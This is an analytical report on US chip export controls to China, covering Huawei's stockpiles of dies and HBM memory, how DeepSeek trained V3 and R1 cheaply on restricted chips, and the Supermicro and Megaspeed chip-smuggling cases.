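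TSMC does not appear to have paid a penalty. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) carried a Reuters report that the US investigation could lead to a fine of $1 billion or more. The maximum fine is twice the value of the unauthorised transactions, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains, so Epoch AI's estimate of the price is consistent with a fine of that size. In February 2026, BIS (2026) described a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, over illegal exports of chipmaking machines to China, as its second-highest penalty ever. The highest was the $300 million Seagate paid in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei, so BIS cannot have fined TSMC $1 billion before the Applied Materials settlement. No settlement with TSMC has become public since.

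How long Huawei's dies lasted depends on whether it started with two million or 2.9 million. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which have one die each. For 2025 they expected 805,000, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs with two dies each. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei used about 0.63 million dies in 2024 and would have needed 1.82 million in 2025. At the beginning of 2025, it would have had 15 months' supply left if it had started with 2.9 million dies, or nine months' if it had started with two million. Any dies that SMIC was already supplying would have made the stockpile last longer.

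### The memory, worked through

Samsung supplied most of China's HBM. It had memory to sell because it had failed to win a place in the leading Western AI chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 11.4 million stacks directly to China, seven million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million.

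Epoch AI uses that total to work out how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, so an Ascend 910B, with 64 gigabytes of memory, needs four stacks, and a 910C, with 128, needs eight.

| | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| China's stock before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80 percent | 10.4 |
| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs | −1.2 |
| Used in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs | −4.9 |
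| Lost in chips that failed packaging | −1.5 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging.

Dividing the stock by yearly use gives a similar result. The 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues expected for 2025 contain 5.8 million stacks, or 7.3 million including packaging losses. At that rate, Huawei's 10.4 million stacks would last about 17 months from January 2025, until around the end of May 2026. This is consistent with what CSIS had heard from industry sources, that Huawei held at least a year's worth. The weakest number is Huawei's 80 percent share of the 13 million stacks. If it had received all of them, they would have lasted 21 months, into autumn 2026.

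### Whether the stocks ran out on time

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year and of TSMC dies by about June 2026. They also expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025 to replace the TSMC dies, which had kept Huawei supplied while SMIC expanded. Huawei had no comparable replacement for the foreign memory. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and concluded that without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025.

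Huawei's HBM stockpile seems to have lasted some months longer than SemiAnalysis predicted. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis estimates that Huawei used much of the stock in 2025 and would use up the rest during 2026. Huawei doesn't publish its inventory, so this estimate comes from a model. The model starts from SemiAnalysis's own figure of 13 million stacks, which makes it only a partial check on the forecast.

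The predicted fall in output did not happen. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Patel and colleagues were about right on domestic memory, which Epoch AI thinks will be enough for 240,000 chips. The leftover stock accounts for another 280,000 and smuggled HBM for about 230,000, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Patel and colleagues report that some HBM entered China attached to non-working chips to exploit the exemption for memory already packaged with a processor. The other 750,000 Ascends are a new model, the 950PR, which replaces HBM with slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. The HBM shortage did arrive roughly when predicted, and it forced Huawei to make half its chips with half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

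### Chips age faster than machines

A stockpiled chip keeps its speed but falls behind newer chips. The speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, so a new chip is 2.6 times as fast as a two-year-old one and 4.3 times as fast as a three-year-old one. The largest training runs also use more chips each year, so a fixed stock becomes a smaller fraction of what the leaders use. Old chips are still useful for running models. Allen notes that Google reports full use of eight-year-old AI chips.

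Stockpiled memory also becomes outdated. Most of Huawei's stock was HBM2E, an older generation whose stacks are too small and too slow for the 950DT, the better of its two new chips for 2026. Huawei could use that stock only to make more of the previous year's 910C.

Stockpiled machines keep producing chips. About 80 dies the size of the 910C's fit on a wafer, and if SMIC's yield is 20 percent, the figure CSIS gives for early 2025, 16 of them work. Matching the stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies would take about 181,000 wafers. If SMIC gave Huawei's AI chips a fifth of the 50,000 wafers a month it expected to make, it would match the stock in 18 months and could then make as many again. Better yields would shorten that time without new machines, and the machines SMIC already has can also make improved Huawei designs.

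Of the four stockpiles, the machines did the most lasting damage to the controls. However, they still need the kind of maintenance that the October 2022 rule restricted, and they limit a chipmaker to roughly the level of technology it bought them for.

### What a delay of a year or two is worth

Defenders of the controls can reply that a stockpile only delays their effect. HBM is a good example, since the controls could have started to hurt Huawei in January 2025 but did not until 2026.

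How much that matters depends on what the two countries are competing for. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will dominate for a century. If they are right, a lead of a year or two may decide the outcome, and a control that starts 17 months late could miss the period it was meant for. At the growth rates used earlier for hardware and algorithms, the frontier's effective compute rises about 40-fold in 17 months. If being first brings no such lasting advantage, and capabilities keep spreading from leaders to followers, the delay shrinks the United States' lead but doesn't determine who wins.

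The argument from speed also supports the controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* calls them "at best a short-term palliative", because China will eventually develop substitutes. But in a short race, a short-term effect may be enough for Washington if it comes at the right time. Harithas expects China to manage for a while by combining stockpiled, smuggled and domestic chips, and to fail once a single frontier model needs millions of them, perhaps by 2030. By then the chips bought in 2023 will be of little use for frontier training and the foreign memory will have been used up long before, but SMIC's machines could still be making dies.

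## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: strong models from restricted chips

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou led by Liang Wenfeng, trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. Both came close to the best American models on many tests, and DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at less than $6 million. Many people took this as a sign that a clever enough company could manage without the chips the United States was withholding.

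DeepSeek let anyone download the models and published an unusually full account of how it made them. Some of its methods would save money on any chip, while others deal with slow connections between chips, the part of the H800 that the export rules had made worse.

### Fewer operations for each word

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, which is a word or part of a word. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all its parameters on every token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3's design, known as a mixture of experts. In each of V3's 61 layers except the first three, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 256 small ones, called experts, plus a shared expert that handles every token. For each token, the model scores the 256 experts and uses the eight with the highest scores.

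If too many tokens go to the same few experts, the chips holding those experts fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when the model chooses eight experts for each token. After every training step, it lowers the number slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

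In a later paper on the project's hardware, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's engineers put the training work at about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, needs 2,448 billion. V3's main training run took 54 days. A dense model of Llama's size would have needed nearly 18 months to process the same text on the same chips at the same speed.

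V3 also saves memory on the record of earlier tokens, which grows as a model writes. An ordinary design with V3's dimensions would store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses them to 512, adds 64 that encode the token's position, and works from the compressed version. At two bytes each over 61 layers, the 576 numbers come to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 kilobytes for Llama. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes in V3 and 66 in Llama, and 66 gigabytes is most of the memory on an H100. The saving mainly helps when running the model, since one chip can serve more people at once.

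DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers. These take half the memory of the 16-bit numbers that developers normally train with, and Nvidia's chips process them twice as fast. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. One unusually large number in a table forces a coarse scale on the whole table, which can round small numbers to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers (128 in a row, or a block of 128 by 128 parameters) its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own group.

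Nvidia's 8-bit circuits also lose accuracy because they add up products with only about 14 bits of precision. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent. Its engineers reduced this error by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They also kept a few sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

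Finally, DeepSeek trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of one. Zhao and colleagues found that the second prediction is right 80 to 90 percent of the time, which lets the trained model generate text 1.8 times as fast.

### Working around the links

A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic but moves more data between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data had to go to the chips holding its experts and back. Without a countermeasure, the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing.

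DeepSeek's main remedy was a schedule called DualPipe, in which the chips compute on one batch of text while the data for another is in transit. Nearly all of the data exchange therefore took place during computation. The engineers also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token bound for several experts on one server crosses the slow network between servers once, and the faster links inside the server then distribute it. In practice, the network carried about 50 gigabytes a second and the internal links about 160, and DeepSeek tuned the system to keep both busy.

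For this workaround, DeepSeek assigned 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to handling traffic, so 15 percent of the units did no useful arithmetic. It also wrote some of the code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, to keep the traffic from interfering with the rest of the work. Zhao and colleagues devised a more compact number format for sending data but dropped it because encoding and decoding could add 50 to 100 percent to the time.

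Only one of V3's main design choices is clearly a response to the export rules. Nvidia had cut the bandwidth of the H800's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, so Zhao and colleagues trained V3 without tensor parallelism, which splits single multiplications across several chips.

The rest of the communication work deals largely with the network between servers, which the rules did not slow down. An H100 normally has a network card of the same speed as an H800's, though Zhao and colleagues present the eight cards in each server as compensation for the H800's slow links. An American company training V3 on H100s would have faced a similar bottleneck and benefited from a similar schedule.

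| Technique | What it reduces | Useful without export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | operations per token | yes |
| Compressed attention record | memory when running the model | yes |
| 8-bit training | computing time and memory | yes |
| DualPipe | waiting for data | yes, for any large mixture of experts |
| Four-server limit | traffic between servers | yes, though tuned to the H800 |
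| No tensor parallelism | traffic inside a server | much less |

### Checking the $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported 2,664,000 chip-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for training V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final training that turned it into an assistant. The total is 2,788,000 chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

The number of hours can be checked against the size of the job. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

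6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 trillion trillion operations, less than a third of what GPT-4 took. Dividing DeepSeek-V3's total by 2,664,000 chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds, gives a useful speed of 343 trillion operations a second per chip. This estimate assumes six operations per parameter per token, which ignores the work of comparing tokens with each other. The fuller count of 250 billion operations per token raises the speed to 386 trillion, and Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion on the cluster. They also measured 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours.

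All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their consistency doesn't prove they are true, but they describe an ordinary training run. A speed of 385 trillion operations per second is 39 percent of the H800's 16-bit maximum, which is normal for large training runs, and only about a fifth of its 8-bit maximum. V3 was cheap to train because it needed so few operations, and DeepSeek did not need extraordinary speed from each chip. Outsiders can verify the model's size but not how much text it was trained on. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as much text, the cost would still have been only about $11 million.

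The $5.576 million covers only the rent for one successful training run, which is much less than many headlines implied. DeepSeek stated plainly that it excludes earlier research and experiments, which were substantial. One trial run for 8-bit training used a model of about 230 billion parameters and around a trillion tokens. At V3's speed, that would take about 110,000 chip-hours and cost more than $200,000, and DeepSeek also needed a 16-bit run for comparison. The figure also leaves out salaries, data collection, and the training of an early R1-type model whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate in its final stage of training.

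It also leaves out the price of the chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, valued 50,000 chips of the H800's generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, in his widely read January 2025 response to DeepSeek, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost $41 million. Rent of $2 an hour per chip would recover that in about 14 months of continuous use, so the rate is sensible for two months' work, but a company that cannot rent the chips still needs $41 million to buy them.

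### How R1 learned to reason

V3 answers directly, while R1 is a reasoning model like o1, which OpenAI first released as a preview in September 2024. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that they first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from V3's base version by trial and error, without showing it any examples of worked reasoning.

In each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program then marked the answers, checking the final result of a mathematics problem or running a piece of code against tests. There was also a reward for laying out the answer in the right format. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to a score:

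score = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. An older method uses a second model, usually about as large as the one in training, to estimate how good each answer should be. Comparing answers within a group makes the second model unnecessary, which saves memory and computing time on any chip.

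Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its working grew longer, and it more often checked and corrected earlier steps, although nobody had shown it how. But the working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

To make R1, the team first trained V3's base version on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the trial-and-error learning. They had that model generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the base version on all of them. In a last round of trial and error, they also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

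R1 roughly matched the December 2024 version of o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. (DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily use the model from China.)

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
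| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA, factual knowledge | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Newer models have long since passed both. At the time, R1 was furthest behind in factual knowledge. V3 had scored 24.9 on the test of factual knowledge, so R1's extra training added little there, and R1 probably inherited most of the weakness from the much more expensive first stage of training.

R1's added cost became public only on 17 September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800s, training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, and preparing training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours cost $294,000. This added about 5 percent to the cost of V3, though headlines such as CTV News' *China's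 DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* gave it as the cost of the whole model. V3 and R1 together cost $5.87 million, not counting preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller model.

Amodei had guessed in January that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". He argued that because reasoning training was so new, spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and that several companies could therefore produce similar models if they had a strong one to start from. He expected this to end soon, as companies raised their spending on reasoning training to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. If he was right, R1 appeared when a shortage of chips mattered unusually little.

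Amodei also called R1 much less interesting than V3 as engineering. One reader disagreed in the comments on *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, citing the view of the team behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, that R1-Zero was more important than R1. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all work in 2025 on this kind of training might owe something to R1. Because the method has been copied so widely, it helps American laboratories as much as Chinese ones.

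### January 2025

The public noticed DeepSeek only after R1 came out. Its app topped Apple's App Store, and NBC DFW reported that its rise had "roiled" American markets. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. According to CTV News, investors worried that low-cost models could threaten the dominance of leading AI companies, including Nvidia.

The timing is odd, because DeepSeek had published V3 and its $5.576 million training cost figure a month earlier. Amodei suspected that R1 got so much attention because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 kept hidden. He found the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". When training gets cheaper, companies have so far used the savings to train better models and have also raised their spending. Allen expected five American companies to spend $450 billion in 2026, which suggests that this pattern has continued.

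Investors and policymakers both cared how efficient methods would affect demand for chips. If the methods made large numbers of chips unnecessary, Nvidia would sell fewer and Washington would gain little by withholding them. But if the methods made each chip more productive, both the chips and the controls would become more valuable.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, a commentary published by the Washington think tank Brookings on 29 January 2025, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress because Chinese engineers who could not get enough chips were finding ways to do more with fewer. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, argued similarly in 2026 that Chinese laboratories found efficient methods because they had less compute, while American ones at first just used more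 of it.

This argument has some merit. A company with 2,048 chips has a much stronger reason to cut the computation per token tenfold than a company with 100,000, even if the method would save money for both. That pressure helps explain why DeepSeek's engineers rewrote Nvidia's communication code.

But the main ideas are older than the shortage. Researchers were already dealing with overloaded experts in 2017, and Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before V3. DeepSeek was the first to publicly make these ideas work at such a scale. Amodei credits the quality of its engineers and denies that the controls were the main reason for their inventions. He also reports that every leading laboratory regularly finds ways to get the same result from less compute, usually by small factors, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. American companies keep most of these methods secret, so outsiders,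 who can see DeepSeek's published methods but few American ones, will tend to overestimate how unusual DeepSeek is.

Even if the shortage did prompt some of the inventions, the controls backfired only if those inventions were worth more than the missing chips. Zhao and colleagues designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". To make up for a cluster one eighth of the planned size, scarcity would have had to make DeepSeek eight times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. For the controls to have backfired, American laboratories would also have had to ignore the results, which DeepSeek made freely available.

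### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei's main argument is that V3 cost about what one should have expected. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time, had cost "a few $10M's", and V3 was somewhat worse, a difference worth perhaps a factor of two in training cost. By these estimates, a model like V3 could cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier and still be on trend.

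Amodei's conclusion is roughly right, but he overstates the time gap a little. By his own account, V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, not a full year. Over that time, a fourfold annual decline in cost makes training 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper, and the allowance for V3's lower quality doubles this to between 4.5 and 6.3. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is within that range. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was nine times cheaper and beat the trend by a factor of 1.4 to 2. If V3 was just as good as Sonnet, the allowance for quality doesn't apply, and V3 beat the trend by about a factor of two even at the $30 million figure.

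So V3 was on the trend or moderately ahead of it. Amodei is not a neutral source, since he heads a competitor and campaigns for stricter controls, and nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. But the true figure would have to be very different from his for V3 to be the break with the past that investors seemed to see. Amodei did think it was new that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

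A result that follows the trend is also weak evidence against the controls, because a delay of 7 to 10 months is only slightly shorter than the delay calculated earlier for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute.

### The chips DeepSeek had

Allen, Lennart Heim of RAND and Amodei also defend the controls on the ground that V3's chips were legal when Nvidia sold them. Nvidia confirmed that the 512 H800s used for R1 had arrived before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. V3 is therefore a good test of the faulty 2022 rule but not of the rule that replaced it. On 2,048 H20s, the chip that Nvidia could sell afterwards, V3's main run would have taken about a year.

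What else DeepSeek owned is less clear. Amodei cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that it had 50,000 chips of the same generation, a mix of H800s, H20s and H100s. H100s were never legal to sell to China, so any that DeepSeek had were presumably smuggled. American officials also suspected smuggling, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. DeepSeek later acknowledged having A100s, which it could have bought legally before October 2022. No public evidence settles the matter. V3's training hours, speed and cluster size are consistent with each other without assuming any hidden chips, but they don't show what DeepSeek used for its many earlier experiments.

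If the estimate of 50,000 chips is right, V3's cluster was only 4 percent of what DeepSeek had, which undermines the story that a tiny company beat much larger ones through ingenuity. Amodei says 50,000 chips is within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had, and concludes that DeepSeek didn't have far fewer resources than they did.

This is a problem for the defenders too, because their other main evidence is a complaint by Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money. He made it in 2024, the year DeepSeek trained V3. If DeepSeek had nearly as many chips as its American rivals, it is hard to see why he would name chips as the main obstacle.

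Liang may have exaggerated, since a Chinese executive who blames the American government can expect sympathy at home. Zhao and colleagues, including Liang, do report a specific limit in a technical paper, though. They had room for 16,384 chips but were, in effect, allowed only about 2,000. That limit is compatible with the estimate of 50,000 chips if many were H20s, which are weak at training, or were being used for experiments or to serve users. The estimate may also be too high. Liang could have been thinking about future needs, since Amodei expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters, for which H800s bought in 2023 would be no help.

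Better hardware would also have helped DeepSeek run its models. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network between H800 servers limits V3 to at most 67 tokens a second for each user, because each token must be sent to its experts in layer after layer. With Nvidia's GB200 system, which joins 72 newer chips by very fast links, the limit is about 1,200. Neither speed is reachable in practice, but the gap matters, especially for reasoning models. Scheduling can overlap the transfers with other work, but it cannot make an individual token arrive sooner.

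I find Liang's complaint easier to believe than the idea that DeepSeek did not need more chips.

### Chinese efficiency in 2026

Chinese laboratories have kept looking for ways to make their models more efficient. In the Fortune article *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Burke, who credits them with newer algorithms that make attention about ten times less complex by picking out the most relevant tokens. Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the others, and the computation it requires rises steeply with the length of the text. V3's compression shrank the record of earlier tokens, and the newer methods also reduce how much of that record the model has to consult. They are particularly useful for AI agents, which work through very long texts.

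Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.6 handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. The American models kept their advantage on the most complex tasks.

A low price is weak evidence of unusual efficiency, though. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it, while the makers of the best closed models can charge more. Prices for a given level of ability also fall quickly across the industry. Amodei notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outperformed it at about a tenth of the price. At that rate, prices drop to a fifth in ten or eleven months. A Chinese model that matches American models from about ten months earlier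 at a fifth of their price is therefore only keeping up with the industry.

In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency offered another explanation for the low costs. They alleged that six Chinese companies had trained on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and that this had let DeepSeek understate its costs when it reported $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. DeepSeek's researchers deny that R1 copied reasoning from OpenAI's models, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by those models. Training on these answers could explain some of V3's quality, but it would not change the number of chip-hours much, because the main run on web pages and e-books accounts for 96 percent of the total.

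The attention methods are the best evidence that Chinese laboratories are still unusually good at saving compute. A convincing test would compare how much compute Chinese and American companies used to train equally capable models at the same date, but the American companies do not publish their figures.

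## Chip smuggling: the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases and the estimates of its scale

Chinese buyers have obtained large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips that US export controls bar American companies from sending them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025. One H100e equals the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts for more than one. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

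The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine tenths of the publicly documented total for chip smuggling. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors have charged three people, one of whom has pleaded guilty. The Megaspeed case rests on journalists' reporting, unfinished investigations and a gap between two counts of chips.

### How diversion works

Most known cases involve diversion, in which someone buys chips through ordinary channels and sends them on to a buyer who is barred from having them. A company in a third country, often in Southeast Asia, orders servers and falsely tells the manufacturer that it will be the end user, which makes the sale look legal. The front company then passes the servers on to customers in China whom brokers have already found.

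Nvidia is usually at least one step away from the smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that it sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres or cloud companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). A chip can therefore change hands two or three times, each time with plausible paperwork, before it leaves for China.

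The United States claims jurisdiction over the chips through all these sales, but other governments have no duty to enforce its export law. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs states in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore does punish companies that lie there about what they are buying. Inside China, selling the chips is legal, so dealers can advertise them openly.

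The profits from smuggling are large. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at 1.5 to 2 times what the server makers charge. In one deal, a seller got $103 million for about 2,000 chips that originally cost roughly $50 million. A Chinese company paying double gets half the computing power for its money, which by the formula used earlier would put it about three months further behind.

### The Supermicro case

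In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds AI servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. The servers contained H100s, H200s and the newer B200, which Epoch AI counts as roughly two and a half H100s.

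The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Company-1 bought over two years, though news reports often treat it as the amount that reached China. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but they give a firm figure for only one period. They say at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025. That is a fifth of the two-year total in about three weeks, which fits their claim that those involved grew bolder over time.

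Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's purchases grew, and they put shipments on hold and ordered audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

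When Supermicro's auditors visited in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. Prosecutors say Sun helped set up some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December, and that he lied to the inspecting officer.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or prove the charges against the other two men. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang has not appeared in court, and Sun's sentencing is set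 for September 2027.

Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the three men had deceived the company, which has cut ties with them. Its independent directors opened an investigation, and in August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. That month, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports, charges that are also unproved. The nine include two Supermicro employees and a senior manager at Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

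### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. American investigators suspect it of sending chips to China, and it denies breaking any export rules. It appears to be a different company from Company-1 in the Supermicro indictment.

Megaspeed's founders incorporated it in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its cloud business began much later and grew quickly. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts the events of late 2023 from New York Times reporting. In October, the United States extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. Three weeks later, ownership of Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang,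 a Chinese businesswoman, to a new company in Singapore. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and raised billions of dollars, which it spent on AI chips. Sellers didn't need a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

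Megaspeed faces two accusations, and either could be true without the other. The first is that it was a Chinese company in disguise, which would make the sales illegal without a licence even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. McGuire's chronology makes this suspicion reasonable, although a company that simply wanted to comply would also change owners shortly after the law changed.

The second accusation is diversion. Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia inspected its sites, it catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. At least some of the difference of about 50,000 could have an innocent explanation. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found from Megaspeed's accounts that it had seven subsidiaries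 in five foreign markets, so Nvidia's inspectors may not have seen everything. Megaspeed also had a legal way to earn money from Chinese customers, because American rules at the time generally let them rent chips abroad.

Nvidia stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, and says it did so before the government acted. The Commerce Department had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent Nvidia a formal letter requiring a licence. Huang told senators that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes. A government investigation may also have influenced the decision, since Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month before the sales stopped.

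Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has also said that Megaspeed raised no "red flags" when Nvidia reviewed it as a customer. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) adds that Megaspeed had no revenue and unclear ownership at the time. Whatever anyone at Nvidia knew, a review that raises no concerns about such a buyer of billions of dollars' worth of hardware is a weak safeguard.

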